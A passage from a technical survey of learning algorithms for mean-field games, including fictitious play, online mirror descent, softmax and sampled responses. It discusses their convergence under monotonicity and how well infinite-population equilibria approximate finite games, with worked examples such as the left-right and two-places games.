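The condition means that when the crowd shifts, the places that gain people become less attractive, on average, relative to the places that lose them. The crowd also must not affect how players move between states. In the two-places game, the sum is −2(p − p′)², which is never positive. If players instead prefer the fuller place, the sum is +2(p − p′)², so the condition fails.

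If the inequality is strict for any two different crowds, there can be only one equilibrium crowd. If there were two, players in each would do at least as well with their own policy as with the other's. Adding these two conditions gives a sum of at least 0, which contradicts the strict inequality.

Cui and Koeppl's experiments fit the condition well. They tested a version of FP on the left-right game, the epidemic game and a lopsided rock-paper-scissors. It reached the equilibrium only in the left-right game, which is the only monotone game of the three. In the epidemic game, the crowd affects each player's chance of infection. In their rock-paper-scissors, if 1% of the crowd switches from scissors to rock, the reward for rock falls by 0.02 but the reward for scissors falls by 0.03, so rock becomes more attractive relative to scissors.

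The failure in the epidemic game may also have a technical cause. Cui and Koeppl averaged action probabilities without weighting them by the number of players in each state. If 90 people in a room all turn left one day and ten people there all turn right the next, the weighted average is 90% left, but the unweighted average is 50%. The weighting makes no difference in the other two games, where players choose only once and all start in the same state. A variant that averaged only the policies did find the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, so monotonicity, though sufficient, is not necessary.

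### Fictitious play and online mirror descent

Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, prove that continuous-time fictitious play reduces exploitability at least as fast as 1/t in monotone games. They tested the discrete-time version on a simulated beach with 100 positions, where players want to be near a bar but away from crowds. Exploitability fell at roughly that rate with exact best responses, and more slowly with best responses approximated by reinforcement learning.

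For separate rounds, they conjectured a rate of t^(−1/2) in all monotone games, by analogy with two-player games. The slow zero-sum games that Abernethy and colleagues constructed in 2026 disprove this. A two-player zero-sum game becomes a crowd game if everyone chooses one action for each role and earns their average winnings against the crowd in each. The monotonicity sum is then always 0, so the game is monotone, but not strictly. FP plays out the same way in both games, so it is just as slow in the crowd game. This argument does not apply to strictly monotone games such as the two-places game.

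Online mirror descent (OMD) avoids best responses. In *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (Perolat, Perrin and colleagues, 2021), players evaluate their current policy against the current crowd, add each action's value to a running total, and play a softmax of the totals. In the left-right game with a step size of 1, the share going left starts at 50% and then moves to 62%, 65%, 66% and 67%. Unlike the softmax iteration at a fixed temperature, OMD has no bias here, because the gap between the totals keeps changing until both directions have the same value. The current crowd settles as well as the average.

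Perolat and colleagues prove convergence in continuous time, but without a rate, for games in which the inequality is strict. The guarantee for fictitious play also covers games where the sum is 0, such as symmetric zero-sum games.

| Method | Condition for the guarantee | Result in the left-right game |
|---|---|---|
| Exact iteration | The step is a contraction | Alternates forever |
| Softmax iteration | High enough temperature | 57% left at τ = 1 |
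| FP | Monotone game, continuous time | Average approaches 67%, crowd alternates |
| OMD | Strictly monotone game, continuous time | Crowd approaches 67% |

In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, OMD consistently converged faster than FP, given a suitable step size. A step size of 1 was sometimes unstable in randomly generated problems, while 0.1 worked reliably. OMD also needs about half as much memory as FP because it doesn't store a separate average policy and best response. Their largest comparison of the two was on the evacuation of a 20-storey building, with 8 billion combinations of position and time. They also ran OMD on a crowd following a randomly moving attraction. That problem had 273 billion states and took 5 terabytes of memory, and FP would have needed 10.

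Guo and Laurière compared eight configurations on a crowd moving through a concert room of 15 by 15 cells. After 1,000 updates, online mirror descent with a step size of 0.1 had the lowest exploitability, about 0.0077 when players moved exactly as intended and 0.00075 when random pushes disturbed them. Iterating exact best responses and iterating softmax responses both kept oscillating at high exploitability. Fictitious play ended closer to equilibrium with exact best responses than with softmax responses. They tested softmax only at a temperature of 0.1, so the softmax iteration might have stopped oscillating at a higher one.

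### Regularised and sampled responses since 2025

Recent papers show that softening also helps in other kinds of games. For games in which players decide when to quit, *Entropy Regularization in Mean-Field Games of Optimal Stopping* (2025) proves that a bonus for randomness makes the best response change continuously with the crowd, and that FP then converges under Lasry-Lions monotonicity. For games with long-run average rewards, *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) proves that the regularised iteration is a contraction and converges geometrically to a unique equilibrium.

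*Beyond Nominal Equilibria* (2026) considers several populations of cautious players, who prepare for the other populations to behave worse than expected. For intermediate levels of caution, its proof of contraction needs not only an entropy bonus but also a second regulariser, on the worst case the players imagine, and extra assumptions about rewards.

*Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games* (2026) gives a method for monotone games that works in separate rounds and converges at a rate of 1/√T after T rounds, the rate Perrin and colleagues had hoped for from fictitious play. The paper also constructs a game in which the method converges no faster than this.

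Sampling a few members of the crowd softens a response much as a temperature does. Suppose each player in the two-places game looks at one random person's last choice and goes to the other place. The share in A goes from p to 1 − p, so 80% becomes 20%, then 80% again. At the even split, this rule has the same slope as a softmax at τ = 0.5, the threshold for stability. Looking at three people and going where fewer of them went is more accurate but less stable. A 60% share in A then becomes 35%, then 72%. If only half the players reconsider in each round, play settles at the even split under both rules.

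*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) gives a proof of convergence for sampled responses in a cooperative game. A coordinator manages n identical agents, such as robots, but can observe only k of them at a time. The coordinator and the agents take turns learning an approximate best response to each other, and they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. The error is of order 1/√k, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on n. Responses made in turn cannot cycle because everyone shares one reward, so the result does not carry over to games like the two-places one, where simultaneous responses overshoot.

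### How well the infinite game stands in for a finite one

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if it is nearly an equilibrium for n players. In the left-right game, suppose each of n players goes left with probability 2/3. Each player adds to the crowd on the side they choose, so the expected cost of going right is 1/n higher than that of going left. A player who always went left would lower their expected cost by 1/(3n), or about 0.003 with 100 players.

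The error, meaning a player's gain from deviating, is usually larger, of order 1/√n. Djete and Touzi (2026), in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, trace this classical result to Huang, Malhamé and Caines. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) finds the same rate for several populations with finitely many states and actions. Most such results limit the gain only on average, so a few players in unusual situations could still gain a lot. Djete and Touzi prove that under strong smoothness conditions the gain is small for every player, regardless of starting position. Under weaker conditions, they prove it for all players except those with extreme starting positions, a group that shrinks as n grows.

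Guo and Laurière's version assumes that the crowd does not affect how players move between states, and it covers only deviations to policies that depend on time and the player's own state. The second restriction matters in small groups. If 100 players each toss a coin in the original two-places game, none can gain by choosing differently in advance. But a player who could see the others' choices first would do about 0.04 better on average, because coin tosses rarely split a crowd exactly in half. That advantage also shrinks like 1/√n.

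Players in a finite group don't need to randomise individually. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) gives each of n players a fixed deterministic policy, in proportions within 1/n of the mean-field equilibrium, and proves that the result is an approximate equilibrium if n is large enough. In the left-right game with 100 players, 67 can always go left and 33 always right. The cost is then 0.67 for left and 0.66 for right, but a player who switched in either direction would have a cost of 0.68, so this is an exact Nash equilibrium.

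The reverse does not always hold. Guo and Laurière point to known counterexamples in which the equilibria of finite games do not approach a mean-field equilibrium as the population grows. Solving the infinite game can therefore miss some equilibria of a large finite game.
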